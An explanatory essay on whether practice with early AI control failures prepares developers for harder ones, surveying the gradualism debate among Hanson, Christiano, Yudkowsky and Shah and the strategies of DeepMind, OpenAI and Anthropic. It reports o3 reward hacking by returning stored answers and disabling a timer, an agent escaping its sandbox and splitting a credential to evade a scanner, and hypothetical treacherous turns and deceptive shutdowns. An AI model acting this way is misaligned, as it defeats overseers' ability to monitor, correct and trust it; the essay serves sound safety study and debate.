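# Does experience with early, smaller AI control problems prepare us for harder ones?

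## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the problem of keeping an AI system within the bounds its developers and users intend, and correctable when it goes outside them. Developers already face small versions of this problem when their systems flatter users, cheat on tests or exceed their permissions. They find out through oversight, in which people or other AI systems check an AI system's behaviour or reasoning, and then they change something and carry on. Some researchers expect later systems to be capable enough that a loss of control would be permanent. The question is whether practice on the small versions prepares people to control those later systems.

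### Four cases

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version began to flatter users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of the cause was reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a good one, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. The tests before launch looked good, and the few users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers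 felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The next case comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer already stored in the scoring program and returned it. The code also disabled the scorer's mechanism for measuring the true running time, so the program appeared both correct and almost infinitely fast. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of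 tasks. On one task from another collection, in which the model could read the whole scoring function, it did so in every run.

Older examples of reward hacking look like misunderstandings. An AI that learned to play a boat-racing game had no concept of boats or of what people wanted from the game. That explanation often fails for o3. When METR asked it whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, and on another task instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR nonetheless judged the behaviour fairly benign, because o3 described openly what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. A year later, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading functions.

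In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported higher-stakes incidents involving an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was improving the training recipe for a small language model, a task that is also a public competition. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the competition's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's rules. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network, and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up. Another time, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later where the scanner could not detect them.

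OpenAI paused access to the model. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as minor. It then restored limited access. The older tests had failed because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. They suited models that worked for shorter periods and stopped when something blocked them.

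The remaining case is hypothetical. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it grows smarter, until it is strong enough to act against people and does so. It then has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. In the story, engineers have spent years dealing with crashes of driverless trucks and mistakes by military drones, and have learned from good data that smarter machines have fewer accidents. That lesson was true of the machines they had studied, but it fails for this AI, which they cannot switch off and repair.

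GPT-4o, o3 and the long-running agent all failed in ways that people could see and act on. The dispute is over how much that experience would help someone dealing with Bostrom's machine.

### The claims that gradualism joins

Gradualism is the view that AI control problems increase in difficulty and stakes in small steps, so that experience with easier problems can be used on harder ones. It rests on three separate claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

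1. Capabilities rise gradually. Each generation of AI systems can do somewhat more than the last, with no great leap between them.
2. Difficulty and stakes rise gradually along with capabilities, so that each serious problem first appears in a mild form, which people survive and can study.
3. What people learn on the mild form transfers. Transfer is the degree to which a lesson, fix or method from one system holds on a more capable one.

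Capabilities can rise gradually without a mild form of a problem appearing first. A contributor to *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion among people working on AI safety, gave the example of an AI that could break into someone else's computing centre, copy itself there, and use the extra computing power to break into better-defended ones. Its chance of getting away with this might improve a little with every generation. While the chance is low, an attempt would most likely end in discovery and shutdown, so a system that weighs the odds makes no attempt. Once the chance is high enough, it tries. Observers would see years of good behaviour and then a serious attack, even though the underlying skill had grown gradually. Others in the discussion doubted that it would go this way. A reckless AI might try too early and get caught, which would serve as a warning, and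 slightly weaker systems might already have exploited the easy targets. Whether warnings come therefore depends on how particular systems behave, and cannot be inferred from gradual growth in capability alone.

Developers can also meet a mild form of a problem early and learn a lesson from it that does not hold later. Reward hacking appeared early and in the open, and did little damage. Suppose a developer responds by having a second model monitor the first for cheating, and lowers the first model's score whenever the monitor catches it. METR warns that such training discourages cheating the monitor can detect and rewards cheating it can't. The crude tricks disappear, and the developer considers the problem solved. A more capable successor then finds tricks that neither the monitor nor the developer recognises. The small problem came before the large one, as gradualists expect, but the fix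 was less useful than they expect.

In the same 2019 discussion, one participant expected that failures short of a catastrophe would come first, "for the same underlying reason" as the catastrophic ones, and that people would notice, understand and fix them. This participant predicted that others would doubt transfer, expecting a "bandaid" rather than a real fix to the cause. The other participant instead questioned whether the mild forms would occur, because they thought very capable systems would have different kinds of problems and saw no reason to expect small ones to appear first as warnings. They would have changed position if shown that every potential problem first arises in a form people can survive.

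### What can carry over, and how much is enough

Transfer covers several things, and one can carry over to a new problem without the others. Knowledge of what goes wrong is the most general. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode that a score based on users' approval can push a model towards flattery, and that changes that each look beneficial can do harm in combination. Neither lesson is specific to GPT-4o, so both could help someone who trains a quite different model. Technical fixes are narrower. A test for flattery would not have helped with an agent that was searching for holes in its sandbox. Even the monitor that OpenAI built for that agent works only if the agent's actions show signs of a forbidden plan.

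Organisations also form habits, which may outlast the systems that prompted them. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it would block launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and assume that its tests would miss things. That last assumption is useful with almost any model. When the long-running agent misbehaved in 2026, it was in limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, which could pause it before outsiders had access. OpenAI does not credit the earlier episode for that arrangement, so the two events don't prove that a habit carried over, but they illustrate what such a habit would look like. People can drop habits under pressure, whereas what they know about reward signals stays true.

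How much we need to learn from early AI failures depends on whether anyone gets another attempt at the harder problems. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that early failures teach something, but people disagree about whether they teach enough for a critical try, meaning a use of AI in which failure would be irreversible, so that nobody could learn from it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks they probably will not teach enough. His 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opens with Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. No technician could reach it there, so its engineers had to rely on what they had understood and built in before launch.

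An example with invented numbers shows the difference between learning something and learning enough. Suppose a system has ten flaws, any of which would be fatal on a critical try, and practice on weaker systems gives developers a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one. On average they will repair nine. That is a good result if they can try again, because they can repair the tenth after it causes a failure. If they can't try again, they need to have repaired all ten, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if the flaws are independent. Raising the chance for each flaw to 99% raises the chance of repairing all ten to about 90%. So two people can read the same record correctly, and one can point to many real lessons learned while the other expects disaster. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 statement of the company's approach, calls insights from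 earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which leaves open whether they teach enough.

### How the question arose

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson thought it unlikely, since most innovation consists of many small contributions. He later applied the same reasoning to control in *An Outside View of AI Control* (Hanson, 2017), arguing that people develop most new ways of controlling machines and organisations after watching real ones at work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he still expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. Bostrom's 2014 book had meanwhile given the opposing worry a form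 that did not depend on speed alone, since a system that hides its aims can mislead people through any number of small steps. When Yudkowsky resumed the debate in 2021 and 2022 with the researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, much of it concerned what people could learn before the first critical try. OpenAI had at first held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It later said it did so because it expected a sudden leap to powerful AI and treated weak systems with outsized caution as practice. It came to see progress as continuous and adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using what goes wrong at each stage to make the next one safer. An earlier statement of OpenAI's plans had added that the company would significantly change course if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of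 policy research, accused the company of rewriting the past and argued that its March 2025 statement leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

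## The case that gradual progress gives enough practice

Hanson and Christiano both think people can learn to control AI from the systems that precede the most dangerous ones. They disagree about how great the danger is and what to do now. Hanson, reasoning from the history of machines and organisations, concluded in 2017 that most work on controlling advanced AI should wait. Christiano thinks a permanent loss of control is quite possible, and expects researchers to learn a great deal from deliberate practice on weaker systems. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each based a safety strategy on some form of Christiano's approach.

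### Hanson's outside view

Taking an outside view means forecasting something from the record of similar things, without a detailed model of how it works. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson took this approach to a future in which software does almost every job. He assumed that no AI would suddenly get far ahead of the rest, that production would matter much more than war and theft, and that nobody would have learned to run copies of human brains on computers.

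Most software in that future would have a narrow job. It could do the job badly, or a hostile person could seize control of it, but doing the job very well would add little risk, even if nobody understood how the software worked. AI safety researchers worry about a very effective system pursuing the wrong aim, and that failure would arise mainly in broad work such as investment, management, law and government. Hanson saw a long record to draw on in these areas. Firms, religions and government agencies can drift until they serve mainly to keep themselves going. This hurts their founders and members most, so those people have had good reason to invent better controls.

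People mostly learned to control complex organisations after those organisations existed. Hanson argues that people a thousand years ago would have gained little by thinking hard about how to control complex firms, and that it was not too late to start once such firms appeared. Designs do become entrenched and harder to change the longer people wait, but he thought people could still make those changes where control mattered enough.

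Hanson also expected most failures to be local. People who let an AI choose their partners might have bad dates, and investors in a firm that an AI manages might lose their money. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) adds that if a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army, and stopped answering to its owners, could do substantial damage before they cut off its supplies. Hanson compared this to a coup, which owners and governments already guard against with fair success. Competition would limit the harm further, since every army faces other armies and customers can go elsewhere. For machines that can hurt bystanders, such as cars and planes, he thought liability insurance would be enough.

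If all this is right, early work on AI control is a poor investment, because people will know more later and money saved now will pay for more analysis then. *AI Risk, Again* (Hanson, 2023) repeats that control efforts work best when people have experience with real systems in use, and compares early planners to someone in the year 1500 trying to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply from the same year, quotes passages in which Hanson expected a shift to a much faster-growing economy, probably dominated by AI, at some point in the next few centuries. He expected the shift itself to last about ten years, which he called "plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal systems that did not share their owners' goals.

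### Which of Hanson's premises have held

Two of the premises have held up so far. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to supply the leading models. As of 2025, general capabilities had also risen without a sudden leap, according to evidence Google DeepMind collected that year.

More recent forecasts leave much less time than Hanson expected. In 2017 he put AI that could do almost all jobs several centuries away, unless brain emulation came first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, finds it plausible that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, meaning a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It also cites surveys of AI researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply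 than people. The date by which respondents gave this even odds moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

The premise that software will have narrow jobs has also held up poorly. One model now writes code, solves mathematics problems, translates and interprets images. In a 2023 post, Hanson could still object that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which he described as self-improving agents with very broad abilities and hidden intentions. The long-running agent that OpenAI paused in 2026 was much closer to that description, since it worked alone on broad tasks and disguised a credential to get it past a scanner.

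These changes weaken Hanson's advice more than his reasoning. He argued for waiting because people learn more from real systems than from speculation about future ones. Broadly capable systems are now in use, so the same reasoning supports studying them now rather than saving the money.

Hanson's claim that failures stay local remains untested, because no AI has yet been powerful enough to cause a global one. In the discussion below *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he objected that his critics could not use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners had missed its early growth. He added that a business watches its revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. A commenter replied that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to let revenue fall beforehand. Hanson's argument is strongest for failures like that of the taxi firm's scheduler, which the firm notices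 because it loses money at once.

Some people now defend an outside view by arguing that AI spreads slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their prediction that regulation and safety concerns will keep it slow, and replies with the example of a chatbot update that a highly influential website released untested. The chatbot then called itself "MechaHitler" and misbehaved for hours. The episode shows that a company may skip testing where no rule requires it. It doesn't refute the prediction for medicine, because a medical device, unlike a chatbot, needs a regulator's approval.

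### Christiano's distinction

Christiano accepts much of what alarms Yudkowsky. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that a takeover could be abrupt, and that there may be no agreed warning beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he nonetheless separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky ran together:

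- Developers have to get alignment, meaning an AI's pursuit of the goals its developers intend, right on the first critical try.
- Developers cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures, small systems that go wrong in the relevant way without doing harm. They can set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and see how far they fall short. He thought they could even study in advance how an AI might behave well to deceive its overseers. Yudkowsky sees that kind of deception as a reason other problems will stay hidden. Christiano answered that deception is another problem researchers can work on, and that solving it would let them see and study the rest.

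He also expected dangerous abilities to appear in stages. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training works against any system that holds its abilities back. Before an AI can design molecular machines, there should be one that has done something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect early notice of what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason to expect early notice of their aims, since a system can perform at its best and still have aims that its developers would reject.

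Christiano also thought that developers could keep training and correcting a system as its intelligence grows, so each correction would have to hold only across a small increase in intelligence. They would not have to apply a method that worked on weak systems directly to very strong ones. He called Yudkowsky's expectation of a drastic shift overconfident.

Christiano's main concession is that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. In most fields, people have to learn because a product doesn't work until someone has solved the underlying problem. Christiano thought this difference made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder as science. He claimed that researchers can practise before the critical try, but he didn't promise that companies would do enough of it, and he put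 little trust in humanity to "rise to the challenge".

### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Christiano's picture of steady training and correction depends on progress coming in manageable steps. Shah and colleagues make this assumption explicit and call it approximate continuity. Under it, general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to those inputs.

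Google DeepMind's definition of continuous progress leaves out calendar time. Suppose 100 researchers need a year to build each new generation of AI. If AI systems then do the work of 10,000 researchers, the next generation arrives in under four days, even though it takes the same amount of work and is no bigger a step. Progress is still continuous by this definition, but people have almost no time to learn from one step before the next.

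Shah and colleagues think such an acceleration is plausible. Much depends on roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software increases research effort, so a value above 1 makes progress speed up even without new computers. They cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for computer vision and three other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

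Shah and colleagues propose to make up for the shortage of time by having AI systems do safety research as well. In the example with invented numbers, developers could then put as much safety work into each generation as before, though AI systems would do most of it in four days. Shah and colleagues also hope for what they call bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already aligned help to align their successors. This works only if the helpers really are aligned. Monitoring may stop a misaligned AI from causing a disaster, but it can't make that AI try its best at research that people find hard to check.

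Approximately continuous progress lets Google DeepMind test its methods on existing systems and discover mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. The company can prepare for abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale and leave others, including those of superintelligence, for later, so it does not need a method that would work on an AI of any power. For example, before any model can copy itself out of the closed environment it runs in, the company can strengthen that environment.

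The assumption comes with several caveats:

- **Foresight is still necessary.** Continuity justifies forecasting from trends, but developers have to choose the right trends and understand what current models can do. Because the harms in question are so severe, Shah and colleagues say that developers cannot wait to see them happen before deciding how to prevent them. Here they part from Hanson.
- **Surprises must be limited in size, number and breadth.** A model should not go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Surprises must be rare enough for developers to afford an emergency response, and each should concern a narrow skill, so that weakness in other skills limits the danger.
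- **Less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins.** If progress became unpredictable enough, nobody could afford adequate protection.
- **Released models can improve after testing.** If outsiders found a much better way to use a model that was already public, many people would gain abilities that had never gone through a safety test.

Approximate continuity directly supports only the first of gradualism's three claims, the one about capabilities.

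### Trial and error as company policy

OpenAI goes further, arguing in a March 2025 statement that if progress is continuous, it makes its next system safe by learning from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing a model shows the company how people use and misuse it, and gives society time to adapt. Shah and colleagues likewise expect a model's many users to discover abilities that its developer has missed. The flattery episode in April 2025 fits this account, since release exposed a problem that the launch tests had missed.

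OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, then instead of releasing the model widely, it might test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but keep the model itself private.

Brundage, who had helped to plan the release of GPT-2, rejected OpenAI's explanation of why it was cautious in 2019. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a leap in AI progress. On his account, the release was already iterative deployment. He thought the retelling contributed to the way OpenAI's statement favoured release.

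Brundage and OpenAI agree that people learn something from staged release, but they disagree about what a company should do at each stage when the evidence is unclear. Small steps make a mistaken release less harmful, but a company still has to decide how much evidence of safety it wants before taking the next one. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also said in the same article that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar.

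Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a procedure for aligning models by trial and error. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change what seems to be at fault and try again. Once the model passes, they release it and continue to monitor it, and if they see a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for the cause. In one early example, Anthropic found reward hacking in partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 and reduced it by adjusting the training.

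The plan depends on two hypotheses: that developers can produce a model that shows no warning signs in a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model is very probably aligned. Anthropic says it is uncertain of both. Repeated attempts can undermine the second, because developers who keep retraining a model until it passes their tests may end up with one that passes without being aligned.

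How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the audits pass every aligned model and wrongly pass one misaligned model in 100. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, only about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, about half of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers would need about 50 attempts on average to get one pass. A long run of failures should therefore lower their confidence in the model that finally passes, and the plan is to change course if they keep failing in the same way. Anthropic thinks that half a dozen excellent and varied audits might stay reliable through thousands of attempts, whereas two or three might fail after a handful.

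Anthropic limits the plan to early AGI that is roughly as capable as human experts. It expects both hypotheses to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, since these systems might find ways around the audits that no human tester had imagined. It hopes that by then earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research.

### How Shah's case has changed

Rohin Shah, now head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, has defended gradualism since he was a doctoral student. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually. He thought AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they could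 fail in ways that caused extinction, and that researchers would fix the causes of those failures instead of hiding the symptoms.

He argued that researchers respond to problems once they see them, and pointed to the large amount of work on fairness that followed the discovery that AI systems treated people unfairly. He thought companies were right to keep using those systems in the meantime because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his view that researchers respond, but it is weaker evidence that they solve problems before more capable systems arrive.

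Shah also thought that an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in a less harmful case. The interviewers asked whether people might see such deception and mistake it for an ordinary error. He thought that was unlikely but had no particular argument against it.

In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave his reasons in a different order. Speaking for himself and not for Google, he first said that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophe happens by default. He thought training might well teach a model to deceive people for a better score. But developers train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so he would expect the model to seek a good score over that period, and an ambition to take over the world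 needs much longer-term goals. He granted that short-term deception might grow into something more ambitious, and thought this plausible enough to justify his work.

His second reason was that people will see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. He added the condition that safety techniques must generalise across the point at which AI systems become able to take over. An AI that could detect that point might do nothing suspicious until it had passed it. Shah answered that researchers can still work early on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers, even if they can't observe a takeover attempt.

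Shah is optimistic, but he took little comfort from how well current models behave. His original worries were about models whose arguments people struggle to follow, or whose reasoning has become too alien to monitor. Current models mostly do not pose those problems, so success with them is weak evidence about later ones and is not enough on its own to justify his optimism.

Shah also distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. He thought capabilities change smoothly enough for a developer to rely on tests of an earlier model, provided the developer sets the warning threshold well below the level of real danger. But the inclination to cause harm could change sharply from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. He said that if the case for a model's safety depends on its good intentions, developers have to test that model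 before they release it. This limits what developers can learn from practice with earlier models, since behaviour may change abruptly even when abilities grow smoothly.

Shah plans the same way. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and he thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim that anyone has already identified every problem that superintelligence will bring. If the team were unprepared for the next period, he said, the options would include slowing down, pausing development and going to governments.

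### The argument step by step

The following case for deliberate practice combines arguments from Christiano, Shah and the companies. Not all of them would confidently endorse every step.

1. **General capabilities rise in small steps relative to computing power, data and research effort. (This premise bears the most weight.)**
2. Serious control problems, or the difficulties underneath them, therefore appear first in systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and people recognise them.
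3. Developers find and correct the causes before they build much more capable systems.
4. The corrections and methods still work on the first system that is capable of taking over.
5. Developers therefore reach the first critical try with enough experience to get through it.

Shah's 2019 estimate of the risk from AI depended heavily on whether progress was gradual. He put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 10%, but at 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He was even less confident in the second number. After such a jump, even careful developers would have had nothing similar to practise on.

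Small steps are not sufficient, however. Methods must also still work on the first system capable of taking over, and this premise has the least direct support because nobody can test a method on such a system without running the risk the method is supposed to remove. Hanson's version of the case avoids this difficulty, because if every failure stays local, no method has to work on the first try. But it assumes that no AI or group of AIs ever becomes strong enough to overpower everyone else.

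## The case that the decisive test will differ from every safe one

Christiano expects practice on weaker systems to prepare developers for the first critical try, while Yudkowsky expects it to fall short. An experiment is safe only if its AI cannot kill everyone, but people most need to control an AI that can. Developers will therefore have to apply what they learn from safe experiments to a case that differs from all of them in that respect, and probably in others.

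### What safe experiments leave out

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He argues that the first critical try comes when an AI first operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone. Such an AI might be able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or to manipulate anyone it talks to.

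He thinks people could solve the problem if they could go back and try again each time an AI destroyed the world, and he would expect them to find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He would accept a powerful AI that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are far from achieving even that with the tries and the time they have.

Developers correct a model's mistakes during training, so they have to survive those mistakes and must train while a misaligned model is still too weak to cause lasting harm. The good behaviour learned in training then has to hold when the model, or its successor, is strong enough to cause such harm. Yudkowsky considers this distribution shift drastic, because a more intelligent system has more options and thinks about them differently. Developers can't avoid it by building only weak systems, since he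 expects somebody else to build a strong one.

A safe test differs from the decisive one partly because the AI is too weak to take over, so if it weighs its odds, it has no reason to try. Yudkowsky compares safe experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, when the borrower can tell that only the larger sum is worth stealing.

He also expects many problems to appear only in very capable systems. One is an AI deliberately making itself look better aligned than it is. If, knowing nothing else, we guess that this deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, then about half of them appear after it. The guess carries little weight by itself, because deception could just as well be one of the last problems to appear, in which case developers would have met most of the others first.

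Christiano's answer is to deliberately produce small versions of the problems expected in later systems and study them. Yudkowsky thinks this works only if developers foresee every dangerous problem, produce each one early, and find solutions that still work later. For example, they could give a weak model a fake chance to overthrow its programmers and train it to decline. He expects such training to produce fixes that would fail in a far more intelligent system. He is right that a single missed problem could be fatal, but his conditions apply to a developer who relies on practice alone. A developer who also monitors the system and limits what it can do may survive some missed problems while those defences hold.

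### Two lost spacecraft and a fallen country

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people in almost every area. He wrote the essay largely because he thought people kept misunderstanding him. He denies ever having claimed that people should ignore weaker AIs and get everything right from pure theory. He uses each of his three main examples to argue against a particular reason for optimism.

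He uses the Viking 1 Mars lander to argue against the hope that developers can repair an AI after they release it. Engineers had designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. AI developers likewise count on being able to retrain a system or switch it off, which helps only with failures that leave those abilities intact. One reader objected that more care on Earth would have prevented the Viking error. The objection is fair, since the example shows how people can lose the means of correction but not that they couldn't have seen the loss coming.

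Yudkowsky cites the Mars Observer in reply to people who trust tests. NASA launched this probe in 1992, as part of a mission that cost $813 million, and lost contact after 330 days, shortly before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, slowly built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can spin a probe in a centrifuge and put it in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth can reproduce eleven months without gravity. NASA had earlier missions to learn from and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. Yudkowsky credits that knowledge with getting the probe as far as it went, but it wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

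Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to argue that experience can mislead. France began building these border fortifications in 1929, and he thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. They left gaps, including the forested Ardennes. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the region, which would leave time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France fell.

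He also uses the war to argue against the idea that gradual change gives people time to learn. German battalions entered France one after another, and France could survive losing many small fights. But it could not study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next one arrived. A long process can consist mostly of survivable steps and still end in irreversible failure.

A reader who cited the military historian Bret Devereaux gave a different account of the Maginot Line, in which France built it to push any German attack into the Low Countries. The French army could then fight one decisive battle there and avoid another long war of attrition. The main battle did take place largely in Belgium, and France lost it after other German forces broke through the Ardennes and encircled its army. On this account the forts worked as intended, so they are a poor example of a defence that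 suited only the previous war.

French war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded them, as Yudkowsky himself mentions. France could not fight the battle again, but a safe test had already pointed to the fatal weakness. Ignoring that result is a different problem from facing a danger that no safe test can reveal.

Another reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Both sides in a war face a critical try and one of them often wins, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. This reader, who largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, thought the danger came from how much the real case differs from safe tests and how hard the task is. Space travel is harder than winning a war because a spacecraft has to work whatever anyone else does, while a side in a war only has to make fewer bad mistakes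 than its enemy.

An AI that attempts a takeover might also get only one good chance, since a failed attempt could alert people. This would help against early systems that are not much more capable than their overseers, but less against an AI that can fail unnoticed and try again, or one whose failed takeover still kills a great many people.

Yudkowsky thinks NASA's methods work only on projects that science already suggests should succeed, so he does not conclude that AI companies should simply be as careful as NASA. A competent aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody knows what a working design would look like. He puts superintelligence in the same class, and adds that people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside language models. This comparison supports his conclusion better than the historical cases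 do, because developers with less theory depend more on trial and error, which a critical try rules out.

### The treacherous turn

An AI might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a spacecraft does not. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project drew this contrast in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay. He imagined a space capsule whose software records whether astronauts are on board and uses that fact in many other calculations, which engineers cannot read. Even many completed test flights would give the engineers little evidence of how the capsule would behave with astronauts on board.

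Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it can win, is an extreme case. In his story, a research team tests the AI in a closed environment before the turn, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases. Anyone who objects has to argue against a clear trend, a long history of false alarms, and industries with a great deal of money at stake. But the trend reverses once the AI can gain more by acting against people than by cooperating. More data from before that point would only make the team more confident.

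Bostrom suggested that an AI might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could malfunction in a way that gives them a reassuring but false explanation, so that they shut it down and trust the next system more. This is especially a problem for gradualism, because the developers would learn false lessons from a small failure.

In another version, the AI starts with no plan to deceive anyone. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Developers who searched its earlier thoughts for a plot would have found none, because the danger came from a goal that had so far produced good behaviour.

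These thought experiments show that an AI with a record of good behaviour could still make a treacherous turn, but not how likely that is. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on Christiano's 2022 essay that AIs may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers failures to study. Those failures would show that deception happens and might help developers find its causes, but they would not reveal how many other systems already deceive well enough to escape notice.

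### Whether good behaviour spreads as far as ability

A treacherous turn requires an AI with goals that its developers would reject. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky was at MIRI, gave a reason to expect such goals even after training seems to have succeeded. He argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. An ability or pattern of behaviour generalises if it still works in situations unlike those in training.

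His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on the most genes, and it produced appetites for food and sex because these helped them do so at the time. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their purpose. They kept the appetites but invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. They also became able to travel to the Moon, although selection had never favoured skill at building rockets.

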